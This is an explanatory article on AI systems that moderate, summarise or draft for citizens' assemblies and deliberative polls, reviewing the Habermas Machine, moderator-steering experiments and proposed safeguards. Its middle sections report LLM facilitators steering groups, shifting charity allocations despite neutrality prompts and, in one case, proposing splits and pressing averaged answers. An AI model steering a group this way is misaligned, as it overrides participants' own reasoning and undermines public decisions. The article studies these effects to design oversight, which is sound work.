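# Procedural safeguards against steering by AI mediators in citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

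## What do AI mediators do in citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls?

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, broadly representative group of people that learns about a public issue, deliberates on it and votes on written recommendations. A deliberative poll also begins with a random sample, but it produces survey results instead of recommendations. Organisers survey participants before and after they deliberate in moderated small groups with balanced materials. Public bodies and researchers use both formats to learn what a population would conclude if its members had the time and information to think an issue through.

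Both formats need someone to keep the discussion going, condense what dozens of people said and, in an assembly, put the group's conclusions into words. Organisers and researchers have begun to give some of this work to large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. An AI mediator is any AI system that moderates a group's discussion, summarises it or drafts text on its behalf. The concern is steering, which happens when the mediator, rather than the participants' own exchange of reasons and information, shifts the group's conclusions in a particular direction.

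### How the two formats work

Assemblies usually have between 100 and 150 members and last several weekends. Organisers invite a large number of people at random. From those who accept, they select a group that mirrors the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and sometimes on attitudes to the issue itself. In the learning phase, members read briefing materials and question experts, stakeholders and campaigners. They then split into small groups, each with a facilitator, to weigh what they have heard. Assembly staff summarise the notes from every table and merge the summaries into a single text that represents the view of the whole assembly. Members discuss and revise that text, then vote on it. The recommendations go to the government, parliament or other body that commissioned the assembly.

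In a deliberative poll, a sample of people answers a questionnaire before any discussion. Participants receive briefing materials that set out competing arguments and meet in small groups with a moderator. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts with differing views, and hears the answers in a plenary session. At the end, everyone answers the questionnaire again, privately. If 40% of the sample supported a measure at the start and 52% at the end, the finding is the 12-point change. Participants don't have to agree with each other or produce a joint text. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes mediation in a poll as mainly managing the conversation in real time and making sure everyone has a chance to speak.

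This difference determines where a mediator can exert influence. Members of an assembly sit at one table and learn what the other tables discussed largely through a summary. They often vote on wording that someone else chose, so a draft that leaves out an objection, or treats one option as the starting point and the others as exceptions, can affect the outcome without anyone having argued for it. A poll records participants' opinions without a draft, so a mediator can affect the result only through the discussion, the briefing materials and the choice of questions for the experts. A mediator can also use these channels in an assembly.

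### Moderating, summarising and drafting

AI appeals to organisers largely because it could cut costs and let more people take part. The political scientist James Fishkin, whose work underlies the deliberative poll, argued that broad participation, political equality and meaningful deliberation conflict with one another: a referendum includes everybody but involves little deliberation, while an assembly deliberates well but includes very few people. Software that does the work of paid facilitators and note-takers might reduce that conflict.

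Moderating is the role AI has already filled at scale. Stanford's online deliberation platform has an automated moderator that shares out speaking time, detects toxic language and identifies stalls in the conversation. In one exercise, 2,069 small groups deliberated on the platform, which would otherwise have required more than 500 human moderators working in 19 languages. Tessler and colleagues cite an evaluation of the platform by Gelauff and colleagues (2023), in which participants rated these discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, such as whether the group considered opposing arguments. The ratings measure participants' experience of the discussion, not whether groups with an automated moderator reach the same conclusions as groups with a human one.

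Summarising means condensing what participants have said, for instance by sorting the notes from 15 tables into themes. Drafting means writing new text on the group's behalf, usually a group statement, which is presented as what the group, or much of it, thinks. In practice the two roles overlap, because one day's summary tends to become the first draft of the next day's recommendation.

AI could also be used at many other points. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a 2025 critical study by Palomo Hernández, cites an inventory of eleven possible uses in citizens' assemblies. The table below lists each use, the role it involves, and whether it has a counterpart in a deliberative poll.

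| Stage | Possible use of AI | Role | Counterpart in a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage | Translation | None of the three | Yes |
| Planning | Clustering public input to help set the agenda | Summarising | Yes, in choosing topics and survey questions |
| Learning | Simplifying and summarising learning materials | Summarising | Yes, for the briefing materials |
| Learning | Suggesting questions for speakers | Drafting | Yes, for the expert panel |
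| Learning | Answering participants' factual questions on demand | None of the three | Yes |
| Deliberation | Facilitating small groups | Moderating | Yes, already in use |
| Deliberation | Measuring the quality of discussion as it happens | Moderating | Yes |
| Deliberation | Playing devil's advocate | Moderating | Yes |
| Deliberation and decision | Aggregating the views of many small groups | Summarising | Not needed for the result |
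| Deliberation and decision | Generating consensus statements | Drafting | None in the standard format |
| Follow-up | Communicating the results to the public | Drafting | Yes, after the second survey |

Translation and on-demand answers fall outside the definition of an AI mediator, although a slanted answer to a factual question can also sway a group. Aggregation and consensus statements matter most for an assembly because they come directly between the members' discussion and their vote. Human staff can merge notes from several tables on a whiteboard in front of the members, who can object on the spot. Members would find it much harder to follow how a language model does this.

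In a deliberative poll, the closest task to drafting is suggesting questions for the expert panel. A system that writes policy statements would add a new kind of output, and Tessler and colleagues accept that this "would constitute an innovation on the deliberative poll".

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is the standard example of an AI system that drafts text for a deliberating group. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, introduced it in the 2024 *Science* article *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to whom they attribute the idea that rational people who deliberate under idealised conditions will reach agreement.

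The system combines two language models. A generative model writes possible group statements. A reward model predicts how much each participant would like each of them. In the *Science* experiments, a group of up to five people took a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" through the following steps:

1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph that gives an opinion and the reasons for it.
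2. The generative model produces a set of candidate statements from these opinions, for example 32 of them, with different wordings and different ways of combining the views.
3. The reward model compares each participant's opinion with each candidate and predicts how that participant would rank them all.
4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots, and the winning candidate goes forward.
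5. Participants see several statements that the system has selected in this way and rank them. A count of these real rankings decides which statement becomes the group's initial one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system generates revised statements from the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques, and participants rank those as well.
8. Participants choose between the initial winner and the revised winner.

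The whole sequence takes about 15 minutes per question.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked ballots. For every pair of candidates, it counts how many voters rank one above the other. A candidate that beats each rival head to head wins. If no candidate does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest victory. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, says the method was chosen because it resists tactical voting and because near-identical candidates do not split one another's support. The second property is useful when a single model writes dozens of similar drafts.

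An invented example shows how the simulated election favours compromise and how much it depends on the predictions. Suppose five people face three drafts. Two prefer A, then B, then C. Two prefer C, then B, then A. The fifth prefers B, then C, then A. Draft B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person likes it best. But if the reward model wrongly predicts that the fifth person prefers C, then B, then A, draft C wins both of its contests by three to two and goes forward in place of B. Participants rank the finalists themselves afterwards, but they cannot vote for a draft that the simulated election has discarded, and they never see the predicted ballots.

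Both models were trained on ratings and rankings from earlier participants, a sample of 2,110 people in the United Kingdom recruited through an online crowd-work platform, few of them over 65. The developers trained the generative model further on those of its own statements that participants had rated above 5 on a 7-point scale. They trained the reward model on participants' actual rankings, split into pairs. The reward model calculates a score for each person and statement, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If statements A and B have scores a and b for one person, the probability that this person prefers A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In tests that removed components one at a time, the simulated election contributed more than any other component to participants' approval of the system's statements.

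This training rewards statements that people endorse, which are not necessarily faithful to what they wrote. In one session that *Habermas Machine* reproduces from the article's supplementary materials, five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning initial statement mostly opposed compulsion. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to increase turnout, a compromise that none of the five had raised. Four of the five ended up opposed to fining people who do not vote. The session shows that a drafting system can introduce ideas that participants did not raise, though a good human mediator might well have made the same suggestion, and one session is not enough to establish that it changed anyone's mind.

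### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 participants in the UK. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's group statements to human-written ones in 56% of cases, a modest advantage. They judged the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority position, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position.

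The human mediators behind that figure came from the same pool of people as the participants, as *Habermas Machine* points out. The experiment therefore compared the system with members of the public acting as mediators, and it offers little guidance on how the system would perform against a professional facilitator who drafts recommendations.

To measure whether groups moved closer together, the experiments also asked participants for their position on the question before and after the session. Groups with an AI mediator ended up less divided than they began, while groups whose members read one another's opinions without mediation did not converge. Human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the AI did, so the effect seems to come from mediation in general. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report on a talk by Tessler and Bakker in Boston, records Tessler's remark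 that the shifts in opinion were small but significant, and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

Convergence alone does not show whether a group moved for good reasons or because of the mediator. To check for bias, the developers converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close each statement was to the majority's and the minority's views. The statements reflected the two sides roughly in proportion to their size after the opinion stage, but overweighted the minority after the critique stage. Overweighting a minority may be desirable in a divided group, but it is an effect of the system that nobody in the group chose. The developers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs.

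The developers also tested the system on a demographically representative sample of 200 people from across the UK, in what they called a virtual citizens' assembly, and the main results held. Unlike members of a real assembly, participants communicated only with the mediator, an arrangement known as caucus mediation, and received none of the expert information that takes up much of an assembly's time. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" when asked at the Boston talk whether it was deliberation in Habermas's sense. He saw more promise in hybrid formats that keep some face-to-face discussion.

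Palomo Hernández objects more fundamentally that the design reduces citizens to producing and rating opinions, and that it overvalues agreement as the purpose of deliberation. He also points out that participants had no say over the agenda. A language model generated the questions from a small set of examples, and the developers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This is reasonable for a laboratory study, but it would be a serious defect in an assembly with public authority, because the wording of a question can favour an answer before deliberation begins.

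### What has changed since 2024

The Habermas Machine runs on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that was already old when the *Science* article appeared. Its reward model has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is very small by current standards. Tessler and colleagues call it "relatively small and dated", but it predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that they gave written instructions and no special training. They attribute this to training the reward model on real human preferences for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations behind the models available in 2026, so the result should not count as evidence that a specially trained system would still do better.

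The 2026 paper, first presented at a Columbia University workshop in April 2025, examines what fairness would require of each component of the 2024 system. For the election, organisers could choose a counting rule that gives minorities more weight. Fair predictions would be equally accurate for everyone, which is hard to guarantee for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues concede that the 2024 system had no mechanism to ensure a representative range of candidate statements; it only prevented exact duplicates.

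Their most practical suggestion is to show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes during the session. In the invented example above, the fifth participant could have seen that the system had ranked C above B for her, and changed it. The system could also ask clarifying questions when it predicts someone's preferences with low confidence.

Tessler and colleagues also outline a way to handle much larger groups. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be far easier than checking one text meant to reflect a thousand opinions. But each level would add another round of drafting, and a distortion in one table's statement could carry into the later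 ones. These ideas have not been tested, and they leave open who should train and run such a system and what happens when participants misstate their opinions to influence the result.

### Six procedural safeguards

Organisers who want an AI mediator's help without its influence over the outcome have six main procedural options. They can set aside a human-only phase, in which participants neither see nor use any AI output. They can require summaries that rest on participants' own words, with provenance, a record that links each part of a summary to the contributions it came from. They can give participants the right to amend or reject an AI draft, with a fallback if they reject it, for example that the group makes no recommendation. They can replace the single summary with competing ones, or with a slate, a set of statements shown together and meant to cover the range of views in the group.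 Organisers and vendors can publish their prompts, including the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI model receives before any participant's words. Finally, organisers can arrange independent oversight, in which people outside the organising team and the vendor have the access they need to check what the mediator did.

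## Can a mediator change what a group decides?

Every mediator influences a group. A facilitator who invites a silent member to speak, or stops one person from dominating, will sometimes change the result, and organisers employ facilitators partly for that reason. Steering is a narrower and more serious kind of influence, in which the mediator pushes the group in one direction and the participants' own reasoning does not explain the shift. Experiments show that human moderators can steer groups. The evidence on AI mediators is newer and harder to interpret.

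### How to tell steering from influence

To measure a mediator's effect on what groups decide, researchers need to compare groups that have the mediator with similar groups that receive everything else. Suppose support for a measure rises from 40% to 52% in groups with an AI mediator. Some of that change comes from the briefing materials, the experts and the discussion, so before-and-after figures alone cannot isolate the mediator's effect. If support rises from 40% to 46% in the groups without the mediator, the mediator accounts for the other 6 points. The comparison works only if researchers assign groups at random and use enough of them for chance differences to even out.

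A 6-point difference can still have an innocent explanation. The moderator may have drawn out a nurse whose account of seeing the measure work in her hospital persuaded people. The moderator would then have influenced the outcome, but through information that a participant held. It would be steering if both sets of groups heard the same facts and arguments, and the moderator kept returning to one proposal until people settled on it.

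Researchers can separate these cases by randomly assigning which of two rival options each moderator favours. If groups tend to vote for the option their moderator favours, the merits of the options cannot explain the pattern. Researchers can also set a problem with a known correct answer and give each participant part of the evidence. A mediator who helps people pool what they know should move groups towards that answer, so a move towards any other answer needs another explanation.

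Neither method transfers easily to a citizens' assembly, because an assembly has no answer key and its organisers would not knowingly appoint a partisan moderator. Evidence of steering there has to come from comparing groups and closely reading what the mediator wrote.

Averages can also hide a mediator's effect. A mediator who always amplifies the first speaker would change many decisions, but in opposite directions, so the average across groups might not change. Instead, results would vary more from group to group.

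### Human moderators who take sides

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) randomly chose which option the moderator would push. Their subjects were 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale University, who decided their own course requirements by binding majority vote. In one discussion they chose between three short papers and one short plus one long paper. In another they chose between a single cumulative final exam and a midterm followed by a narrower final. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

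The researchers randomly split the students into 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. For each discussion, they randomly assigned the moderator to stay neutral, back one option or back the other. Moderators who took sides read out three short scripted arguments, at the start, middle and end of a 15-minute discussion. Beyond that they could only nod or shake their heads, and some complained that the script left them unable to influence anyone.

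Votes shifted toward whichever option the moderator argued for. With a neutral moderator, 83% of students voted for three short papers and 17% for the long-paper option. When the moderator argued for the long paper, its share rose by 20.5 percentage points, to about 12 of 32 students, compared with the five or six expected at the neutral rate. When the moderator argued for short papers, their share rose by 14 points. In the exam vote, 94% of students with a neutral moderator chose the midterm option, and that share fell by about 20 points when the moderator argued for a single final. The moderator's scripts used information that the professor had already given the whole class, so the students who changed their votes were probably not responding to new facts.

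The effects were clearest when the moderator backed the less popular option. Arguments for the more popular one had weaker and mostly insignificant effects, since hardly anyone was left to persuade. The published significance levels also look overstated. Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent observations because the groups were formed at random. But students who spend 15 minutes in the same discussion with the same moderator no longer vote independently, so each vote really compares 24 groups. The direction of the results is convincing, but their size is uncertain.

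The same experiment contains an example of influence that is not steering. In some groups, again chosen at random, everyone had to have an opportunity to speak before anyone could speak twice. In the vote on papers, this rule raised support for the unpopular long paper by about 17 points, nearly as much as a partisan moderator did. The rule favoured neither option, but it may have helped the minority by giving its members a hearing. It made no significant difference in the exam vote, where the minority was tiny.

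Evidence from outside the classroom comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, where the UN Development Programme organised a national deliberation on economic priorities. The moderators were randomly selected civil society leaders and public officials, and some ran more than one meeting. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), whose study Spada and Vreeland summarise, could therefore check whether meetings with the same moderator resembled one another more than meetings with different moderators. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and participants' opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences.

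That is a large effect in a real national process, but the design is weaker than the one at Yale. The researchers did not assign the leaders' opinions and recorded them only a week after the meetings, so a leader might have absorbed the group's view rather than influenced it. Humphreys and colleagues thought this unlikely, because it would require leaders who were both very influential and very easily influenced. Imai and Yamamoto published a critical discussion of the study in 2010.

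Farrar and colleagues (2009), by contrast, found no robust differences in policy views between participants whose moderators took an active approach and those whose moderators stayed passive. None of these moderators expressed an opinion. The simplest explanation that fits all three experiments is that moderators change a group's conclusions when they convey their own preferences, while how actively they manage the conversation may matter much less.

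A moderator's status probably matters too. Community leaders and officials have standing that a graduate student lacks, and a laboratory experiment by Park (2012) found that moderators whom participants saw as more expert had more influence. Familiarity with the issue may also matter. Spada and Vreeland expected the Yale students to be harder to persuade than residents trying to make sense of a municipal budget, because the students understood their options and cared about them.

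An AI mediator has features of both sides of this divide. Like Farrar's moderators, it declares no preference and organisers present it as neutral. But it says much more than a passive chairperson, chooses which contributions to repeat, and may seem like an expert to some participants.

### Charity money and the AI facilitator

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such effects in decisions about real money. They ran two experiments in which 879 participants, in groups of three, helped decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the division by text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more weight in the final payout, so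 participants had a reason to converge.

The first experiment (204 people) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all given the same short prompt. The second (675 people) used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion. The other had a list of common problems, such as premature agreement or uneven participation, and intervened when it detected one. Every group went through all three conditions in random order.

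The primary outcome was consensus, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within a group with the disagreement expected by chance. The researchers converted alpha to a score of (300 × alpha + 100) / 4, limited to between 0 and 100. Complete agreement scores 100, and agreement no better than chance scores 25. The table shows the main results of the second experiment.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
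|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in consensus score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Allocation to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by the facilitator per discussion | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

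Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly. There was little room for improvement, because at least half of the groups in every condition reached virtually complete agreement. But groups with a facilitator gave significantly less of the money to the Global Fund for Women, a charity that funds women-led organisations (p < 0.001). An organiser who checked only whether the facilitator increased agreement would have missed this change.

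The charity received $712 of the $6,281 that the second experiment distributed. If all groups had decided as the unfacilitated ones did, it would have received very roughly $65 more. This estimate ignores the extra weight given to groups in close agreement. The amount is small, but a shift of 5.5 points could decide a close vote in an assembly.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators caused the shift by restating what participants had proposed. When a facilitator repeats one participant's unusual split in a tidy summary, the numbers become a reference point for everyone else and seem more legitimate. The researchers base this on transcripts, in which facilitators often restated specific percentages, and on the finding that the charities whose allocations varied most also shifted most.

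One transcript shows how this could work. Three participants were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One had chosen 40/40/20. Another had given everything to the animal charities but was willing to change. The Gemini facilitator restated both positions, noted that the second left the orphans with nothing, and soon asked whether the group would accept the more extreme split, 50/50/0. It also invited a case for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, but nobody made one, and the group agreed on 50/50/0. However, all three participants already preferred the animal charities, so they might well have agreed on this split without the facilitator.

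A GPT-5 mini facilitator went further in another group. It opened by offering three splits as starting points, and one of the three participants picked one instead of proposing their own. It then repeatedly averaged the latest answers and asked people to accept the result until time ran out. Its prompt was only to help the group agree on an exact allocation, and did not prohibit proposing one.

### How far the charity evidence goes

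The steering analysis was not part of the original plan. The researchers chose the number of groups to detect changes in consensus, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitation styles make 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would look significant by chance. The number of comparisons alone does not undermine the result, because a strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.003 and both p-values for the Global Fund for Women fall below that.

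How the researchers counted observations matters more. Each group discussed a given charity once, which leaves roughly 75 groups per condition for each charity. The three members of a group gave nearly identical answers after discussion. If the test treated those answers as three independent observations, it overstated the evidence. The standard error would be too small by a factor of up to 1.7 (the square root of 3), and correcting it could raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. Parisi and colleagues used Welch's t-test but do not specify whether they ran it on groups or individuals.

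The researchers report a second case of steering, in which Gemini increased allocations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare in the first experiment. The evidence for this case is weaker still, because every group in that experiment had an AI facilitator and the unfacilitated baseline has to come from the second experiment. The researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately rather than assigning them at random, so differences between the two samples could have produced the result.

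The explanation also fits the data imperfectly. Restating unusual proposals should push a group towards whatever unusual proposal someone made, which could be high in one group and low in another. It would lower the average for one charity only if the unusual proposals about that charity were mostly low. The summarising facilitator also restated proposals more, yet it moved the average for the Global Fund for Women less than the problem-spotting facilitator, which mostly asked questions, most often asking participants to justify their choices or confirm that they really agreed.

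Another possibility is that some participants found the charity hard to defend once the facilitator asked for reasons. In one group without a facilitator, a participant called it "too vague" and wanted to know what the money would pay for. If questions like that explain the shift, it came partly from participants' own reasoning and would be influence, not steering. Participants used words such as "because" and "therefore" about equally often in all three conditions, which counts against this explanation, but word counts are a crude measure of reasoning. Only an experiment that controls what the facilitator repeats and asks could settle the question.

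The study's design limits what it implies for assemblies. Its participants chatted by text for five minutes in groups of three strangers, while assembly members talk face to face over several weekends. Assembly members would have more time to notice and resist a push, but also more time to absorb it, so longer discussions might weaken the effect or strengthen it. The study also did not test a human facilitator, so it cannot show that an AI steers more than a person would, and the experiments at Yale and in São Tomé suggest that people can steer a great deal.

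The prompts in the second experiment told both facilitators to be neutral. They told the summarising facilitator not to suggest allocations or introduce its own ideas, and the problem-spotting facilitator not to lead or persuade. If the shift is real, telling the facilitators to be neutral was not enough to prevent it.

### What participants notice

Participants in the charity study preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The chats show little sign of this. Participants sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and the messages were no more evenly spread among the three of them. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than its three participants combined, and in the first experiment GPT-5 mini wrote almost six times as many. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", although people can reasonably feel included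 because someone acknowledged their point, even if they spoke no more than before.

Their claim about trust has much less support. They write that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the outcome, which would be alarming if true. But the questionnaires had no question about trust, only questions about satisfaction, feeling heard, how well the group worked together, comfort with the AI and whether it made the discussion more productive. Scores for feeling heard and working together were marginally lower with a facilitator than without one, and satisfaction was the same. Participants preferred the facilitated discussions when they compared all three rounds afterwards, but this does not show that they trusted them more.

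Even the weaker finding should concern organisers, who often judge a process by how participants rate it. Participants in the charity study could not know what their group would have decided without the facilitator, and neither could the members of an assembly. They may therefore rate a process highly even if the facilitator steered them, so high ratings should not count as evidence against steering.

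### Do groups decide better with an AI facilitator?

A shift in a group's decision might be welcome if it makes the decision better. Researchers can test whether it does with a hidden profile task, in which each member knows some facts that the others don't, and the best option becomes clear only when they combine what they know. Groups often fail these tasks because they spend their time on facts that everyone already has. The tasks suit the study of steering because a facilitator who does not know the facts can bring groups to the right answer only by helping them use their own information.

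Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. They randomly assigned each group to work unaided, to see a single message encouraging members to share what they knew, or to have a human or an AI facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants with no special training. The core instructions for both human and AI facilitators were to make sure that everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

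The AI facilitator helped people share information. Groups with it mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than unaided groups did. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But their decisions did not improve. The best city was the choice of 31% of unaided groups, 21% of groups that saw the message, 30% of groups with a human facilitator and 23% of groups with the AI, and the differences were not statistically significant.

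The sample was too small to rule out an effect on the decision. With about 70 groups in each condition, the results for AI and unaided groups are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 6. The researchers chose the sample size to detect differences in how many facts groups shared, which is much easier than detecting differences in their decisions.

The groups' main difficulty was using the facts. If groups with an AI facilitator had added up the positive and negative facts that came out in their own discussions, 63% of them would have picked the best city. Members began with a personal set of facts that favoured the wrong city, and information about that city was more strongly associated with the final choice than information about the others. A facilitator who gets everyone talking does not necessarily make people less attached to their first impression.

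Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a very different result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a study of 138 groups of three choosing the best of three candidates for a university post. Without facilitation, all three members chose the correct candidate in 32.6% of groups (15 of 46). With an AI facilitator, the figure was 56.5% (26 of 46), both when the facilitator wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. The odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high in each AI condition as without facilitation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the effect is statistically significant but its size is very uncertain.

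After new messages arrived, their facilitator called GPT-5 to score three possible interventions from 0 to 100 on how much each would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message that presented an alternative when agreement was forming quickly. If the highest score was above 70, a second call wrote the message. Otherwise the facilitator sent nothing.

The two studies differ in many other respects, any of which could help to explain the contrasting results.

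| Feature | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' starting information | Favoured the same wrong city for everyone | Pointed to a different candidate for each member |
| What counted as the best option | Highest total of positive minus negative facts, a benchmark set by the researchers | Most "exceptional" attributes, a rule explained to participants |
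| Payment | Flat fee | Fee plus a bonus if all members chose correctly |
| AI model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing of interventions | Every 90 seconds, and whenever a participant addressed it | When the system judged that one would help |
| Challenge to early agreement | None | Devil's advocate messages |
| Definition of success | A majority reported the best city as the group's choice | All three members voted for the correct candidate |

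The devil's advocate messages are a plausible cause of the improvement, since they targeted the attachment to early favourites that the other facilitator did not address. The starting information is another plausible cause, because three members who disagree from the outset have to exchange facts to decide, whereas members who all arrive with the same wrong preference have no reason to argue. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time within the same task.

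The second study defined success strictly, counting a group as a failure even if two of its three members chose correctly. Groups with an AI facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may come from groups in which a correct majority persuaded the third member. In an assembly, a mediator that turned majorities into unanimous votes would not obviously improve anything.

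The facilitator in the second study did not know the candidates' attributes or which candidate was correct. It could not have led groups to the right answer by favouring it, so the gain must have come from information that the participants held. Organisers want this kind of influence. The researchers could not determine how the facilitator produced the gain. Groups that shared a facilitator revealed more private facts about the correct candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups), but groups whose members received private messages did just as well without a significant increase in the facts they revealed.

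The result is little evidence of whether an AI mediator would be safe in an assembly. In a hidden profile task, steering produces wrong answers that researchers can count. When a group discusses a voting age or a carbon tax, there is no answer key to show whether a mediator that unsettles an early consensus is exposing a weak argument or eroding a position that most members hold for good reasons. Córdova and colleagues consider it an open question whether this kind of facilitation helps when there is no correct answer.

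### The automated moderator in deliberative polls

These questions matter most in practice for deliberative polls, where Stanford's automated moderator is already in use. Participants rated it well, but given the charity study, those ratings are little reassurance that it does not steer groups.

The moderator only manages the flow of the conversation and, unlike the charity facilitators, does not summarise proposals. It is more like the moderators in Farrar's experiment, where moderating actively rather than passively made no robust difference to participants' views. But the Yale result on turn-taking suggests that a rule about who speaks when can change votes, at least when a sizeable minority holds the less popular view.

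Human moderators are not a neutral baseline either. Spada and Vreeland point out that groups tend to move towards more extreme positions in laboratory discussions without moderators, but not in deliberative polls, which have them. They suggest that the moderators may be part of the reason. Professional facilitators are often trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, and both could unintentionally dampen disagreement. If so, an automated moderator that matched the results of human ones might also reproduce their bias.

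A proper comparison would randomly assign a poll's groups to automated moderation, human moderation or, where practical, no moderation. Researchers would compare the change in participants' private answers question by question, because a moderator could move opinion on one topic and leave the rest alone, just as the charity facilitators changed some allocations without changing the overall level of agreement. They would also need to judge the evidence by the number of groups, not the number of participants.

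A small bias in an automated moderator would matter more than the same bias in a person, because the errors of different people partly cancel out. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random for this reason. If 15 human moderators each shift their group's support for a measure by a random amount, typically 5 points in either direction, the average over the 15 groups is typically off by only about 1.3 points (5 divided by the square root of 15). If a single AI model moderates all 15 groups and shifts each by 3 points in the same direction, the average is off by 3 points, and adding more groups does not reduce the error.

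## Does it help to have people deliberate without the AI?

Organisers can limit a mediator's influence by keeping it out of part of the process. They can do this in three ways, and each addresses a different problem.

In the first design, participants talk before they see any AI output. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or framing one sees. Suppose an assembly table spends an hour on a proposed bus lane and writes its own list of concerns, including night-time noise. If the AI's summary later omits noise, the members will notice. If they had read the summary first, they might never have raised the issue.

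In the second design, participants talk after the AI has produced its output and before they vote, so that nobody votes on a draft the group has not examined. Even with the software off, members who go through the draft line by line are still discussing the issues it selected, so this phase is not strictly human-only. In a stricter version, members would put the draft away and say in their own words what they want to recommend before comparing that with the draft.

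In the third design, people do all the interpretation, including grouping the ideas, naming the themes and writing the text, while the AI only transcribes or translates. The aim is to preserve participants' sense of ownership over the conclusions. The AI also can't steer through summaries or drafts, because it writes neither. It can still have some influence, for instance if it translates "we could ban it" as "we should ban it". The people who write the summaries can steer too, as the moderators at Yale and in São Tomé did.

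A deliberative poll has no draft to examine, so its closest equivalent to the second design would be a final small-group session without the automated moderator, before the second survey.

### The case for leaving interpretation to people

The fullest argument for the third design comes from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that an assembly is valuable both for its recommendations and for the practice it gives members in skills that democracy needs, such as listening, giving reasons and reaching a shared judgement. Members lose that practice, they argue, if software does the work.

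To decide which uses of AI are acceptable, they borrow David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen a human ability and tools that replace it. An abacus strengthens the ability to calculate, because people who learn arithmetic on one can still calculate without it. On this basis they sort the uses of AI by how much practice participants lose. With transcription, translation and captioning, they lose almost none. With a first-pass summary they lose some, which may be acceptable in a large or multilingual assembly if members go on to question and revise it. Handing over the interpretation itself removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation.

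Their evidence on interpretation comes from facilitators. At a practitioners' meeting in May 2026, one said that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process". Others said that when an AI does this work, there is an "instant lacklustreness" and the energy leaves the room. Zakia Elvang, of the Danish organisation We Do Democracy, described a "layer of plastic wrap" between participants and results that are supposed to be theirs.

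These reports deserve attention because facilitators watch many groups closely. But they are the impressions of a few people, and nobody measured participants' energy or sense of ownership or compared similar groups with and without the AI. A dull summary or an awkward pause while the software ran could have caused what the facilitators saw. Facilitators also have a professional interest in the answer. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few tools have been through Krakauer's test, so they have to reason about the likely direction of each tool's effect.

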